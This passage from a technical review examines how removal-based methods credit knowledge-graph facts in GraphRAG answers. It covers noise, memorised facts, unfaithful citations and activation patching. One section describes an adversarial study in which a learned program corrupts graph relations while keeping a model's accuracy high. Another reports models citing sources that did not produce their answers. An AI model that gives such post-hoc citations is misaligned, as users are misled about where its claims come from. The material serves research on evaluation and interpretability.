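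A deletion can also change the answer by changing what the system retrieves. The retriever returns a subgraph $R(G)$ from the graph $G$, and the model gives an answer $A(S)$ from a subgraph $S$. Deleting a triple $t$ before retrieval gives the answer $A(R(G \setminus \{t\}))$, while deleting it after retrieval gives $A(R(G) \setminus \{t\})$.

Deleting a triple before retrieval can produce a very different score from deleting it afterwards. Suppose t1 (D directed F) is deleted before the retriever starts from F. The retriever can no longer reach D, so t2, t3 and t4 disappear as well, and the model can rely only on its memory. If t1 is deleted after retrieval, the other three triples stay in the prompt, and the model may still answer "K" because K is the only country there. So t1 could get a high score from one procedure and almost none from the other, and both scores would be correct. If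 the retriever returns a fixed number of triples, deleting one also makes room for another.

| Method | When the removal happens | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| KG-SMILE | Before retrieval | Retriever and model |
| KGRAG-Ex | After the path search, before the article search | Article search and model |
| XGRAG | After retrieval | Model alone |

KG-SMILE also uses a language model in retrieval. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues describe prompting it for sequences of relations, which the system uses as plans for finding paths in the graph. A deletion could therefore affect the plan, the retrieved paths or the final answer, and one coefficient covers all three.

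The entry for XGRAG follows its equations, which describe rerunning only the generator. Li and colleagues also leave out the passages of ordinary text that LightRAG would normally supply, so the model reads only the altered subgraph. However, their estimate of the computation needed includes a full "retrieval backbone invocation" for every change, which makes it less clear whether retrieval is rerun too. If the software did repeat the retrieval and use the result, the scores would also reflect the retriever's behavior.

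Whether to delete a fact before or after retrieval depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who maintains the graph and wants to know how deleting a fact would change users' answers should delete it before retrieval. An auditor who wants to know how the model responds to the text should delete it afterwards. Running both tests shows how much of the effect comes from the retriever.

### Random variation between runs

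When the same prompt can produce different answers, some of the changes that follow a deletion are not caused by it. Balanos and colleagues do not report which model answered the questions or its temperature. Li and colleagues took more care, setting the temperature to 0 (a caption gives 0.1) and telling the model not to vary its opening sentence. Even at temperature 0, some commercial services return slightly different answers, because rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

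A researcher has to run the unchanged prompt several times to know how much the answers vary by chance. None of the three papers reports such runs. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues come closest. Their answers varied little across 50 runs, but they made small changes to the graph each time.

A few repeats can be enough when the effect is clear. Suppose five runs on the full path all give "an association" and five runs without the hypertension node all give "a sequence". If the deletion had no effect, all 252 ways to divide the ten answers into two groups of five would be equally likely, and only one gives this exact split. The published example appears to contain one run of each kind, which provides no such evidence.

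Noise can also raise some elements' scores more than others'. Judging by its totals, discussed above, KGRAG-Ex seems to credit a removed relation to the entities on both sides. If it treats triples the same way, the middle entity on a path of three takes part in five of the seven removals (its own, two relations and two triples), and each end entity in three. With a 10 per cent chance of a random change in each run, the middle entity would gain 0.5 points on average and each end 0.3, even if no removal had any real effect. Hypertension is the middle entity in the medical path. It also takes part in all three removals the paper prints, while pulmonary hypoplasia takes part in none.

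### Missed negations and inflated scores

Comparing answers by the similarity of their embeddings adds further errors. Suppose deleting a triple changes "Drug X is safe in pregnancy" to "Drug X is not safe in pregnancy". If the two sentences had a similarity of 0.95, the deleted triple would get a raw importance of only 0.05. Another deletion might shorten the answer to "Yes, it is" and get a much higher score without changing the advice. Li and colleagues do not test how their measure handles negation.

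In XGRAG, dividing by the highest score can then make trivial differences look large, as two invented questions show.

| Element | Question 1: similarity | Question 1: raw score | Question 2: similarity | Question 2: raw score | Normalised score for both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Third | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

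The answers to Question 1 barely changed whatever the researcher removed, while the answers to Question 2 changed a lot, but the user sees the same ranking and scores for both. If repeated runs on the unchanged prompt for Question 1 had an average similarity of 0.98, all three of its scores would be within the noise, yet the second element would still count as important under XGRAG's threshold of 0.5.

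Dividing by the highest score also spreads any error in that score to all the others. If a chance rewording raised the second element's raw score in Question 1 from 0.02 to 0.04, the normalised scores of the other elements would halve.

### KG-SMILE's perfect fit

The near-perfect fit of KG-SMILE's regression raised the suspicion that it had at least as many coefficients as runs. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues do not state the number of coefficients, but another figure in their results counts against this suspicion. Alongside $R^2$, the share of the variation that a formula accounts for (1.00 in the preferred configuration), they report an adjusted value, which penalises formulas with many predictors:

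$$\hat{R}^2 = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{N_p - 1}{N_p - N_s - 1}.$$

$N_p$ is the number of runs, and $N_s$ is the number of predictors, the parts of the graph that receive a coefficient. For one version of the regression, the researchers report an $R^2$ of 0.99999998 and an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.99999996. The adjustment doubled the gap between $R^2$ and 1, so with 20 runs the fraction $19/(19 - N_s)$ must be about 2, which makes $N_s$ about 9 or 10. Allowing for rounding, $N_s$ could be from 6 to 12. A number near ten also fits the researchers' division of their graph into ten parts and the recurring ninths in their accuracy scores, which suggested about ten nodes.

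That estimate comes from a Bayesian version of the regression. If the preferred version had the same predictors, it had too few coefficients to guarantee a perfect fit to 20 different removals. A perfect fit could still arise in at least two ways. First, when an answer depends on a single element and the temperature is 0, the similarity may take only two values, one with the element present and one without it, and a single coefficient reproduces both exactly. Many of the diabetes questions look like this, so the perfect fit could be genuine. Second, many of the 20 runs may have been repeats. If each run removed one of ten parts, there would be only ten different inputs, and a formula with ten coefficients and a constant could match any answers to them.

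The paper doesn't show which of these happened. Even a real fit would only show that a linear formula works when one element decides the answer. For the film question with all four triples, the best linear formula misses the true value by as much as 7/16, so a perfect fit to a varied set of removals from that graph would be a reason to check the software for errors.

### Controls

Each of these faults has a fairly simple control.

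| Possible fault | Control | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged text | Delete whole triples, and also swap them for unrelated ones | Only edits that leave gaps change the answer |
| Amount of text removed | Remove the same number of triples at random | Random removals have as large an effect |
| Changes in retrieval | Keep the retrieved material fixed | The effect disappears |
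| Random variation | Rerun the unchanged prompt | Unchanged runs differ as much as edited ones |
| Missed negation | Check whether each answer implies the other | A contradictory answer got a low importance score |
| Normalisation | Report the raw scores as well | The highest raw score is within the noise |
| Uninformative regression fit | Predict the results of removals left out of the fit | The predictions are poor |

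Random removals require a subgraph with enough triples to choose from. If the subgraph has only four, a researcher could add a few irrelevant triples to the prompt and measure the effect of removing them.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that avoid some of the noise. They keep the response fixed and measure how an edit changes its probability, as ContextCite does, which removes the effects of random sampling and embedding errors. These methods require access to the model's token probabilities, and they don't fix damaged text or changes in retrieval.

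For the medical question, five runs on the full path and five for each of the seven removals would take 40 runs, with the retrieved articles held fixed. Five more runs could replace both triples with complete but unrelated ones, and another five could rename the hypertension node "PPHN". These 50 runs are fewer than RAG-Ex's average for medical entrance exam questions. If the model still answered "an association" with the unrelated triples, it hadn't needed the hypertension path to reach that answer, and the gaps left by the removals would become the most likely cause of the change. If it switched to "a sequence" with the unrelated triples but kept its answer with the renamed path, we would have much stronger reason to think that the content of the path had misled it.

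## Facts the model already knows

Even with all these controls, a researcher could misread a score of zero, because the model may have learned the fact in training. Suppose F is a famous film and the retrieved subgraph contains only t1, which names D as the director, and t4, which gives K as D's country of birth. After the researcher deletes t4, the model still answers "K". The remaining triple, t1, doesn't mention a country, so the answer presumably came from training.

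Deleting t4 gives it a score of 0 for at least two kinds of model. One ignores t4 and always answers from memory, and the other takes "K" from t4 and uses memory only when t4 is missing. Their answers differ only if t4 contradicts the fact in memory, for instance because someone has changed t4 to name another country, L.

| | t4 intact | t4 deleted | t4 changed to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores t4 | K | K | K |
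| Model that reads t4 and falls back on memory | K | K | L |

The difference matters to the person who maintains the graph. If she corrects an error in t4, the correction will reach users through the model that uses t4, but the other model will keep giving the answer it learned in training.

A model's memory of a fact acts like another copy of it. Yuan and colleagues could hide every known copy in a document at once, but there is no comparably simple way to hide a fact stored in the model's weights.

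Models do seem to fill gaps in a graph from memory. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG* (Zhou, 2025) tested GraphRAG systems on graphs with missing knowledge and found that they often relied on memorised facts. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) gave six models 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, each with a subgraph of 50 triples, and then swapped each subgraph for one that belonged to another question. With a prompt that allowed the models to use their own knowledge, the swap lowered average F1 (word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one) from 0.627 to 0.231. Almost all of the remaining score came from memory, since F1 with the wrong subgraph was 0.551 where the model could answer without a graph and 0.006 where it could not.

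Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *MissDiag* that even when accuracy falls after a removal, the cause is unclear. The system may have lost evidence it needed, failed to use what was left, or given a correct answer in words that the scoring program rejected. In their tests, removing triples next to the answer did the most damage, while removing triples around the entities in the question often did none. A removal may also do no damage because the model already knows the removed facts.

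### Altered graphs and unchanged accuracy

Falsifying facts, unlike deleting them, can show whether a model uses their content. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues altered every edge in a graph and measured how well models performed afterwards. The models' architectures predate GraphRAG. For question answering, BERT-Base encoded the question and a candidate answer, a separate graph encoder turned the relevant subgraph into numbers, and a classifier combined the two, so the language model never read the triples as text. The researchers also tested recommender systems that use a graph to predict which music or films a person will choose.

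They altered the graphs in five ways:

- Relation swapping exchanges the relations of two randomly chosen edges.
- Relation replacement gives an edge the relation that a scoring program rates as least plausible.
- Edge rewiring connects an entity to one that was not its neighbour.
- Edge deletion removes all but ten edges from the whole graph.
- RL-RR also replaces relations, but a program learns by trial and error which replacements make the graph implausible while keeping performance high.

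The table gives percentage accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using a graph encoder called MHGRN. For the recommendations, made by a system called RippleNet, it gives the AUC multiplied by 100, so chance is 50.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Last.FM (music) | MovieLens-20M (films) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.41 | 62.00 | 50.75 | 91.30 |
| Original | 57.21 | 68.00 | 56.23 | 97.46 |
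| Relation swapping | 53.42 | 67.30 | 56.23 | 97.46 |
| Relation replacement | 52.22 | 67.60 | 56.22 | 97.45 |
| Edge rewiring | 52.22 | 67.00 | 53.74 | 93.42 |
| Edge deletion | 51.00 | 67.60 | 45.98 | 90.22 |
| RL-RR | 55.52 | 67.70 | 56.28 | 97.25 |

Raman and colleagues conclude that performance can survive drastic changes to a graph. That is true of OpenBookQA, where no alteration lowered the score by more than one point, and of changed relations in the recommender graphs. But on CommonsenseQA, the original graph raised the score by 3.8 points, and the four simple alterations removed that whole gain. RL-RR kept about half of it. Since RL-RR searches for alterations that don't reduce performance, its success shows that a model can still answer well with a badly wrong graph, but not that ordinary errors in a graph are usually harmless.

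On OpenBookQA, a graph cut to ten edges gave almost the same score as the full one, although the model with no graph scored six points lower. In another of their tests, they replaced the encoded subgraph with zeros, and MHGRN still scored 66.40, which is 4.4 points above the model with no graph. Zeros contain no facts, so most of the advantage cannot have come from facts that the model consulted while answering. Perhaps training with a graph had improved the rest of the model, which would explain why cutting the graph to ten edges made little difference.

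These results are consistent with the idea that something other than the graph's facts can produce the answers, but they don't show that memory produced them. They are also averages, while an importance score is about one answer. Average accuracy can stay the same even when many individual answers change.

In the same study, three people rated the paths that received the most attention from MHGRN on questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the unaltered graph averaged 0.081 for relevance on CommonsenseQA and 0.111 on OpenBookQA. The raters agreed only slightly with one another, but they evidently found few of these paths helpful.

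### When the text contradicts memory

GraphRAG models read triples as text, so more recent work on false text in prompts is a better guide to how they behave. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, cites some studies in which models relied too much on memory and others in which they mostly followed the documents. In one of the studies it covers, models readily accepted a false claim when it was the only evidence in the prompt, but tended to keep to their memory when the prompt also contained evidence for the remembered answer.

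*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and other models made two kinds of error on questions that require a model to combine a new premise with what it already knows. They sometimes ignored the premise and sometimes followed the prompt blindly. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that every model it tested lost between 9.7 and 29.9 per cent in performance when retrieved passages contradicted the model's memory.

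*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect when models were given false triples. Nine open models turned sets of one to nine triples about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some sets were true, some were false because the researchers had swapped in other real entities, and some contained invented entities. Another language model, Kimi K3, graded how accurately the sentences reproduced the triples, from 1 to 5. Sentences based on false triples scored only 0.049 lower than those based on true ones. With a different grader, which agreed less well with human judgments, the gap was 0.177.

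Memorized facts did occasionally override the triples. One triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve every value.

Turning a triple into a sentence doesn't require knowing anything about its subject, so this result may not extend to question answering. *Task Matters* (2025) found a clear effect on tasks that do require knowledge. Every model did worse when a passage contradicted what the model remembered, even under instructions to ignore its own beliefs and rely only on the passage. GraphRAG is closer to these tasks, so an operator can't assume that a model instructed to use only the graph will do so.

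### Citations added after the fact

Some systems ask the model to cite a source for each statement, but the model can also add a citation to a statement it produced from memory, so the citation doesn't always show where the statement came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if it is correct and the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

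Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?", with a retrieved document that gives the answer as Berlin. The model may take the answer from the document and cite it, or it may give an answer it learned in training and then find a document that supports it, which they call post-rationalisation. The user sees the same answer and citation in both cases.

Under their definition, a citation can be faithful even if the cited document has a removal score of zero, meaning that deleting it doesn't change the answer. They write that if someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, the model may still reach the same statement another way, for instance from memory.

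One experiment tested whether irrelevant additions could change a citation. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for retrieval-augmented generation, answered questions that people had typed into a search engine, using five documents for each question. The researchers then took a short statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again.

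| Document that received the statement | Cases prepared | Rate at which the model then cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1,344 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 55% |

The model repeated the original statement in only 63 to 70 per cent of cases. The rates seem to count only those cases, since the 12 per cent is 116 out of 936, and 936 is about 70 per cent of 1,344.

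According to the abstract, answers often lack faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is how often Command R+ cited a document that the researchers had doctored, in the condition where it did so most. The experiment did not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the article was still in the prompt.

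With a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and in 2.9 per cent on a set that used other web pages. These rates are not directly comparable with the 57 per cent, because Khan and Bhuyan also counted cases in which the statement did not reappear. In their control for the random passages, which had no planted words, the models cited an unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so the planted words caused nearly all of the effect.

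They ran the same test on three search agents that other groups had built by training this model further, with rewards mainly for correct answers. None cited sources more faithfully by this measure, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

Both experiments show that a few matching words can determine which source a model cites, but they don't show that the answer came from memory. The model might have learned from the article that Ledger played the Joker, then chosen its citation on the second run by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could also reasonably cite the one with the planted words, since it does contain them. To find out whether the answer about Germany came from the document, one would have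 to change "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the text and see whether the answer changed too.

### Deleting a triple and falsifying it

The same change works for a triple. A researcher runs the film question with t4 intact, deleted, and changed to name L as the country of birth. If the original answer is "K", there are four main outcomes.

| Answer with t4 deleted | Answer with t4 changed to L | What this suggests | What it leaves undecided |
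|---|---|---|---|
| K | K | The answer did not need t4. | Did the model ignore t4, or read the false version and reject it? |
| K | L | The model follows t4 when it is there and has another source when it is not. | Did it also take "K" from the true version? |
| Not K | L | The answer depended on what t4 said. | Did the model understand the relation, or copy the only country in the prompt? |
| Not K | K | Something like t4 had to be there, but the model did not take the country from it. | Did t4 remind the model of the fact, or did deletion disturb it in some other way? |

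Deletion alone would give t4 a score of 0 in both top rows. The replacement distinguishes the two rows, which is the main reason for adding it. KGRAG-Ex, XGRAG and KG-SMILE don't include this test. XGRAG does replace names, but with synonyms, so the facts stay true.

Even an answer of "L" doesn't show whether the model used the triple in the original run, because a model might ignore a triple that agrees with its memory and use only one that contradicts it. The triple and the memory both supported K in that run, so no answer could have shown which one the model used. Finding out would require measurements inside the model.

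The result in the bottom row could happen in at least two ways. *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions* (2025) argues that triples can "awaken" knowledge that a model already has. Its experiments removed the path that contained the answer, and the related triples that remained still helped. A sentence about D's country of birth might likewise awaken the model's knowledge, even if it names the wrong country. Alternatively, the model may have an instruction to use only the supplied facts. It might then decline to answer when the prompt has no information about D's birth, but give the country it learned in training when the prompt has some.

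The model may also answer the altered prompt with a third country or respond that the fact looks wrong. Researchers should report these answers separately, because they show that the change had an effect but not that the model accepted L.

The false fact should also be plausible, so L should be a country that D could have come from. *Task Matters* found that less plausible passages had less influence when the task called for the model's own knowledge, so an absurd replacement could make a model appear not to use t4. *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Dell’Oro, 2026) uses four versions of a graph with progressively larger alterations, which would let a researcher see how large the alterations must be before a model stops following the graph.

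If t2 and t3 are also in the prompt, they still imply K after t4 is changed. An answer of "K" would be hard to interpret, since the survey suggests that models favour memory when some of the evidence agrees with it. The researcher should change all the triples that imply K together, and delete them together for the comparison. The result then applies to those triples as a group.

### Asking the question without a graph

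Running the model without the graph is also useful. If it still answers "K", what it learned in training is enough to explain why deleting t4 made no difference. If it doesn't, training may still have contributed. The model might not have learned who directed F but might have learned where D was born, in which case t1 would be enough for it to produce the country.

The wording of the prompt can change this baseline a lot. Canedo's six models had an average F1 of 0.035 when the prompt contained no facts and told them to answer using only the provided facts. With a different prompt that asked them to answer to the best of their knowledge, they reached 0.299. The stricter instruction kept them from giving many correct answers that they could otherwise produce.

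When Canedo used the same strict instruction with and without the graph, adding the graph raised F1 by 0.268 on questions whose answers took three steps through the graph and by 0.147 on those that took four. The four-step result came from only 12 questions and could be due to chance. In an earlier comparison, the graph had seemed to lower F1 by 0.082 at three steps and 0.338 at four, but Canedo retracted that finding because the prompt without the graph also had a less strict instruction.

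A researcher therefore needs two baselines to interpret a removal score. The first keeps the system's own instruction but empties the graph, to show what the model outputs in this system without any triples. The second asks the question without the graph or the instruction, to test whether the model can answer from its training. If the model gives the answer only in the second, a high score for t4 may mean that the triple allowed the model to give an answer it had already learned.

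With five repeats of each prompt, testing one triple takes 25 runs, five each for the original, the deletion, the replacement and each of the two baselines. Each additional triple adds ten runs, so testing all four film triples one at a time would take 55.

The baseline would also help explain the model's mistake on the exam question about the baby whose kidneys never formed. This test would remove the whole hypertension path and leave the retrieved articles unchanged. If the model then answered "a sequence", the path had probably led it away from an answer it could otherwise have given. If it still answered "an association", the path was not necessary for the mistake.

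### Do stronger models make removal less informative?

A model that has memorised more facts can replace more of the triples that a researcher deletes, so more importance scores would probably be zero, and more of those zeros would be ambiguous.

Some evidence suggests that larger models can answer more questions from memory. When Yuan and colleagues hid every known copy of a fact, GPT-6.1 Sol kept a larger share of its correct answers than three much smaller models did, though some of those answers may not have come from memory. When Canedo gave models the wrong subgraph and a prompt that allowed outside knowledge, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.387 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.027. Removing all the evidence would therefore have looked far less damaging for GPT-5 than for Haiku. But the gap could reflect a greater tendency to ignore an irrelevant graph as well as a better memory.

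There is also evidence that stronger models follow the text more closely. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, models with over 100 billion parameters were better at recognising false triples. They made 52 to 54 per cent of their classifications correctly, compared with 33 to 36 per cent for the smallest models and about 33 per cent by chance. They also reproduced the triples more accurately, whether true or false, and usually repeated a triple even when they recognised it as false. If this carried over to question answering, stronger models would more often give both "K" after deletion and "L" after replacement. Their removal scores would then be misleadingly low, because they would be using the triples that scored zero.

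An instruction to use only the graph can instead raise removal scores. A model that follows it will stop answering when a needed triple is removed, even if it could answer from memory, so nearly every fact it needs could score high. Stronger models may well follow the instruction more closely. *Task Matters* gives some reason to doubt that models will fully comply, since the models it tested still drew on memory after being told not to.

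Memory is much less of a problem for private or very recent facts, which could not have been in a model's training data. The tests of the scoring methods used more familiar material, such as "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and basic facts about diabetes, for which a low score is especially hard to interpret without a baseline. To measure the effect of model strength directly, one could run the deletion and replacement tests on the same questions with models of different sizes and count how many zero-scoring triples still change the answer when falsified.

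## How the model used a fact

When deleting a triple changes the answer, the model could have used that triple in several ways. These lead to different answers when the question or the graph changes.

### Different uses with the same score

Suppose the prompt for the film question contains only t1, which names D as the director, and t4, which gives K as D's country of birth. The model answers "K", and deleting t4 changes the answer, so t4 scores 1 on a yes-or-no measure. t4 would score 1 for any of the uses below, but other tests could distinguish between them.

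| What the model did with t4 | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Copied the only country in the prompt | Change the sentence to "D once went on holiday to K." The answer stays "K". |
| Combined it with t1 | Add another director, E, who was born in M. The answer stays "K". |
| Was reminded of a memorised fact about D | Change K to L. The answer stays "K". |
| Was misled by it | Look up where D was born. The answer is wrong. |

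A triple can mislead a model through any of the other uses. If the graph gives the wrong country, the model will be wrong whether it copies the country or combines t4 with t1.

Real models do seem to copy a name from the prompt where one would expect them to combine two facts. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, gave Llama2-7B pairs of statements with invented names, such as one placing a species in a genus and another placing that genus in a family. The model could then complete a sentence about the species' family when the prompt contained only one pair. When they added a second, unrelated pair, the probability of the right family fell by half, and the wrong family became about as likely. The model had apparently been picking a family from the prompt without following the link through the genus. With one pair, the statement about the family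 would get a high importance score whether the model followed the link or just copied the name, because deleting the statement removes the right name from the prompt. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also failed the test, though all three models are small and no longer recent.

### Whether the hypertension node helped

In the exam question about the baby whose kidneys never formed, deleting the hypertension node changed the model's answer from "an association" to "a sequence". If "a sequence" is the official answer, the node did not help the model answer correctly, although most people who read the message to the user would assume it did.

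The path suggests how the node might have misled the model. It presents the shortage of amniotic fluid and the underdeveloped lungs as two risk factors for hypertension, which sounds more like an association than a chain of causes. It omits both causal steps that make the case a sequence, from the kidneys to the fluid and from the fluid to the lungs.

But this account doesn't fit all the runs. Deleting the second triple left only one risk factor, and the model still chose "an association". Perhaps the words "risk factor" suggested that answer, but deleting the node left both of these labels in place and the answer still changed. It is therefore unclear whether the node's content misled the model. A researcher could test this account by replacing the path with the missing step, "oligohydramnios causes pulmonary hypoplasia", and checking whether the model then chooses "a sequence".

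Balanos and colleagues labelled every entity by type and counted how often removing entities of each type changed the answer. The counts were highest for diseases, symptoms and body parts, and they took this as a sign that these types play a key role in the model's reasoning. But diseases make up 31 per cent of the entities in their graph, so they would account for many of the changed answers even if type made no difference. The benchmarks include official answers, so the system could also report which entities led the model to right answers and which led it to wrong ones.

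### Two models with identical scores

Suppose the prompt now contains all four triples, and F is again too obscure for the model to remember. Two models could both use t1 to find the director but find the country differently. The chain-first model works out the country from t2 and t3 (D's birthplace is C, and C lies in K) and uses t4 only if the chain is broken. The direct-first model reads the country from t4 and uses the chain only if t4 is missing.

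| Triples in the prompt besides t1 | Chain-first model uses | Direct-first model uses | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| t2, t3 and t4 | t2 and t3 | t4 | K |
| t4, with at most one of t2 and t3 | t4 | t4 | K |
| t2 and t3 | t2 and t3 | t2 and t3 | K |
| At most one of t2 and t3 | no complete route | no complete route | not K |

Without t1, neither model can connect the film to a country. The two models therefore give the same answer for all 16 subsets of the triples. They take different routes only for the full prompt, whose answer the user wanted explained.

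Write $v_{\text{chain}}$ and $v_{\text{direct}}$ for the complete lists of answers from the two models, and $\phi$ for any method that calculates scores from such a list. Then

$$v_{\text{chain}} = v_{\text{direct}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi(v_{\text{chain}}) = \phi(v_{\text{direct}}).$$

This holds for single removal, Shapley values, interactions between pairs, minimal sufficient sets and any future method that uses only these answers. The earlier models with facts *a* to *d* had the same single-removal scores but different lists of answers, so more runs could distinguish them. More removals cannot help here, because the lists are identical.

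Statistics has a similar problem. *When to Trust* (2026), which applies causal methods to GraphRAG, notes that several causal models can produce the same observational data. Researchers usually intervene to tell such models apart. In the film example, the researcher has already intervened on every triple in every combination, but this doesn't distinguish the two models because they differ only in what happens between the prompt and the answer.

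One could reply that real reserve routes are rarely perfect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mention an experiment in which researchers disabled part of a model and backup parts made up only about 70 per cent of the loss. If the reserve route is weaker, deleting t2 should slightly lower the chain-first model's probability of "K", while deleting t4 should leave it unchanged. The direct-first model would show the opposite pattern. ContextCite, which records probabilities, might detect this difference. But inferring the route from the probabilities would require a further assumption, because every triple that mentions K may make "K" more likely just by repeating the name.

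### Making the two routes disagree

Replacing a fact can distinguish the two models even when removing it does not. If someone changes t4 to name L, the direct-first model answers "L" and the chain-first model answers "K".

However, the altered prompt contains a contradiction that the original lacked, and this may change how the model answers. A model might use t4 when all the triples agree, but use the two triples in the chain when they conflict. It would answer "K" and be mistaken for the chain-first model. Another model might normally follow the chain but switch to the more explicit statement when there is a conflict, and so be mistaken for the direct-first model.

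Changing t3 as well doesn't solve this. If t3 and t4 both name L, the prompt is consistent again, but both models answer "L". The answer can show which route a model used only if the routes lead to different countries, and then the prompt contradicts itself.

A researcher can get around this problem by using two names for the same country. Suppose t3 places C in Czechia and t4 gives D's country of birth as the Czech Republic. The facts agree, but the name in the answer may show which fact the model took it from. The researcher would then swap the names and repeat the test, in case the model tends to use one name regardless of which fact contains it.

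Even then, a model might take the fact from one triple and the name from somewhere else. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed 100 names in short prompts and asked Qwen3-8B to repeat them. When they stopped the surrounding words from taking in information from the name, the model gave a different name for the same person almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". They conclude that copying the exact words and recovering who is meant require different computations. A model could therefore use t3 to find the country and still write "the Czech Republic".

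### Activation patching step by step

Researchers can also trace how a fact moves through the model. A language model processes its prompt in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from one token to another, and others called MLPs transform the information at each token. The numbers these components produce are called activations. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers found a small set of attention heads that copy text from long prompts.

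Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) calls it one of the foundational techniques for studying how language models work internally. The procedure in Heimersheim and Nanda's guide has six steps, which for the film would go as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, here the original prompt and one in which t4 names L.
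2. Choose which activations to copy, such as the output of one attention head at the last token of the prompt.
3. Run the model on the altered prompt and save those activations.
4. Run it on the original prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones.
5. Measure how far the output has moved from "K" towards "L".
6. Repeat for other heads and other positions.

For the fifth step, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to compare the model's scores for the two answers before they are converted into probabilities. Adding 2 to an answer's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

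The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. In one of their examples, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation locates the parts that deal with the language. In the film example, a researcher could keep K in t4 but change "country of birth" to "favourite country". If no patch from this prompt affected the answer, the model had probably copied the country without using the relation.

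Replacing activations in the original run with those from the altered run tests whether the original activations were necessary for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. Denoising copies activations from the original run into the altered one to test whether they are enough to restore the answer. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, noising them one at a time detects neither, just as deleting t4 alone has no effect on the film answer. Denoising one at a time also misses both components if the model needs them together.

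Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show how badly backups can distort the results. They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. Earlier work had found one group of heads that supplies the name and a backup group that takes over when the main group is disabled. The basic measure of a group $M$ is

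$$\text{NIE}_M = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')),$$

where $a$ is the original prompt, $a'$ is the altered one, $M(a')$ stands for the activations of $M$ on the altered prompt, and $Y$ is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. By this measure the backups came out at 0.74 and the main heads at only 0.14, because the backups made up for most of the loss whenever the researchers patched the main heads.

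They then held a set $W$ of later components at the values these had on the original prompt:

$$\text{NIE}_{M;W} = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a)).$$

A backup head cannot take over if the researcher holds it at its original value. Halpern's definition of causation handles the example of Suzy and Billy's rocks in the same way. Averaged over many choices of $W$, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

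The same approach could separate the two film models. A researcher would take the information that reaches the answer from t4 in the altered run and copy only that into the original run, holding the components outside that route at their original values. The score for "L" should then rise in the direct-first model and stay the same in the chain-first model, which was taking nothing from t4. The contradiction between K and L could not trigger a different process, because the components that might respond to it would keep their values from the consistent prompt.

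Real models probably don't separate the two routes this cleanly. Their output is a sum of contributions from many components, so both routes may contribute to the same answer. Patching would then show a partial effect for each route, and it would be wrong to describe either as the one the model used.

### Studies of models that read retrieved text

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, used patching to compare answers from the prompt with answers from memory. They wrote a short context for each of 1,000 factual questions and edited it in two ways. To make the model answer from the context, they replaced the true answer with a similar false one, for instance changing the Space Needle's location from Seattle to New York. To make it answer from memory, they replaced the true answer with something meaningless, such as a dash. They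 then patched in activations from an unrelated context and looked for the smallest set of components whose patching made the answer very unlikely.

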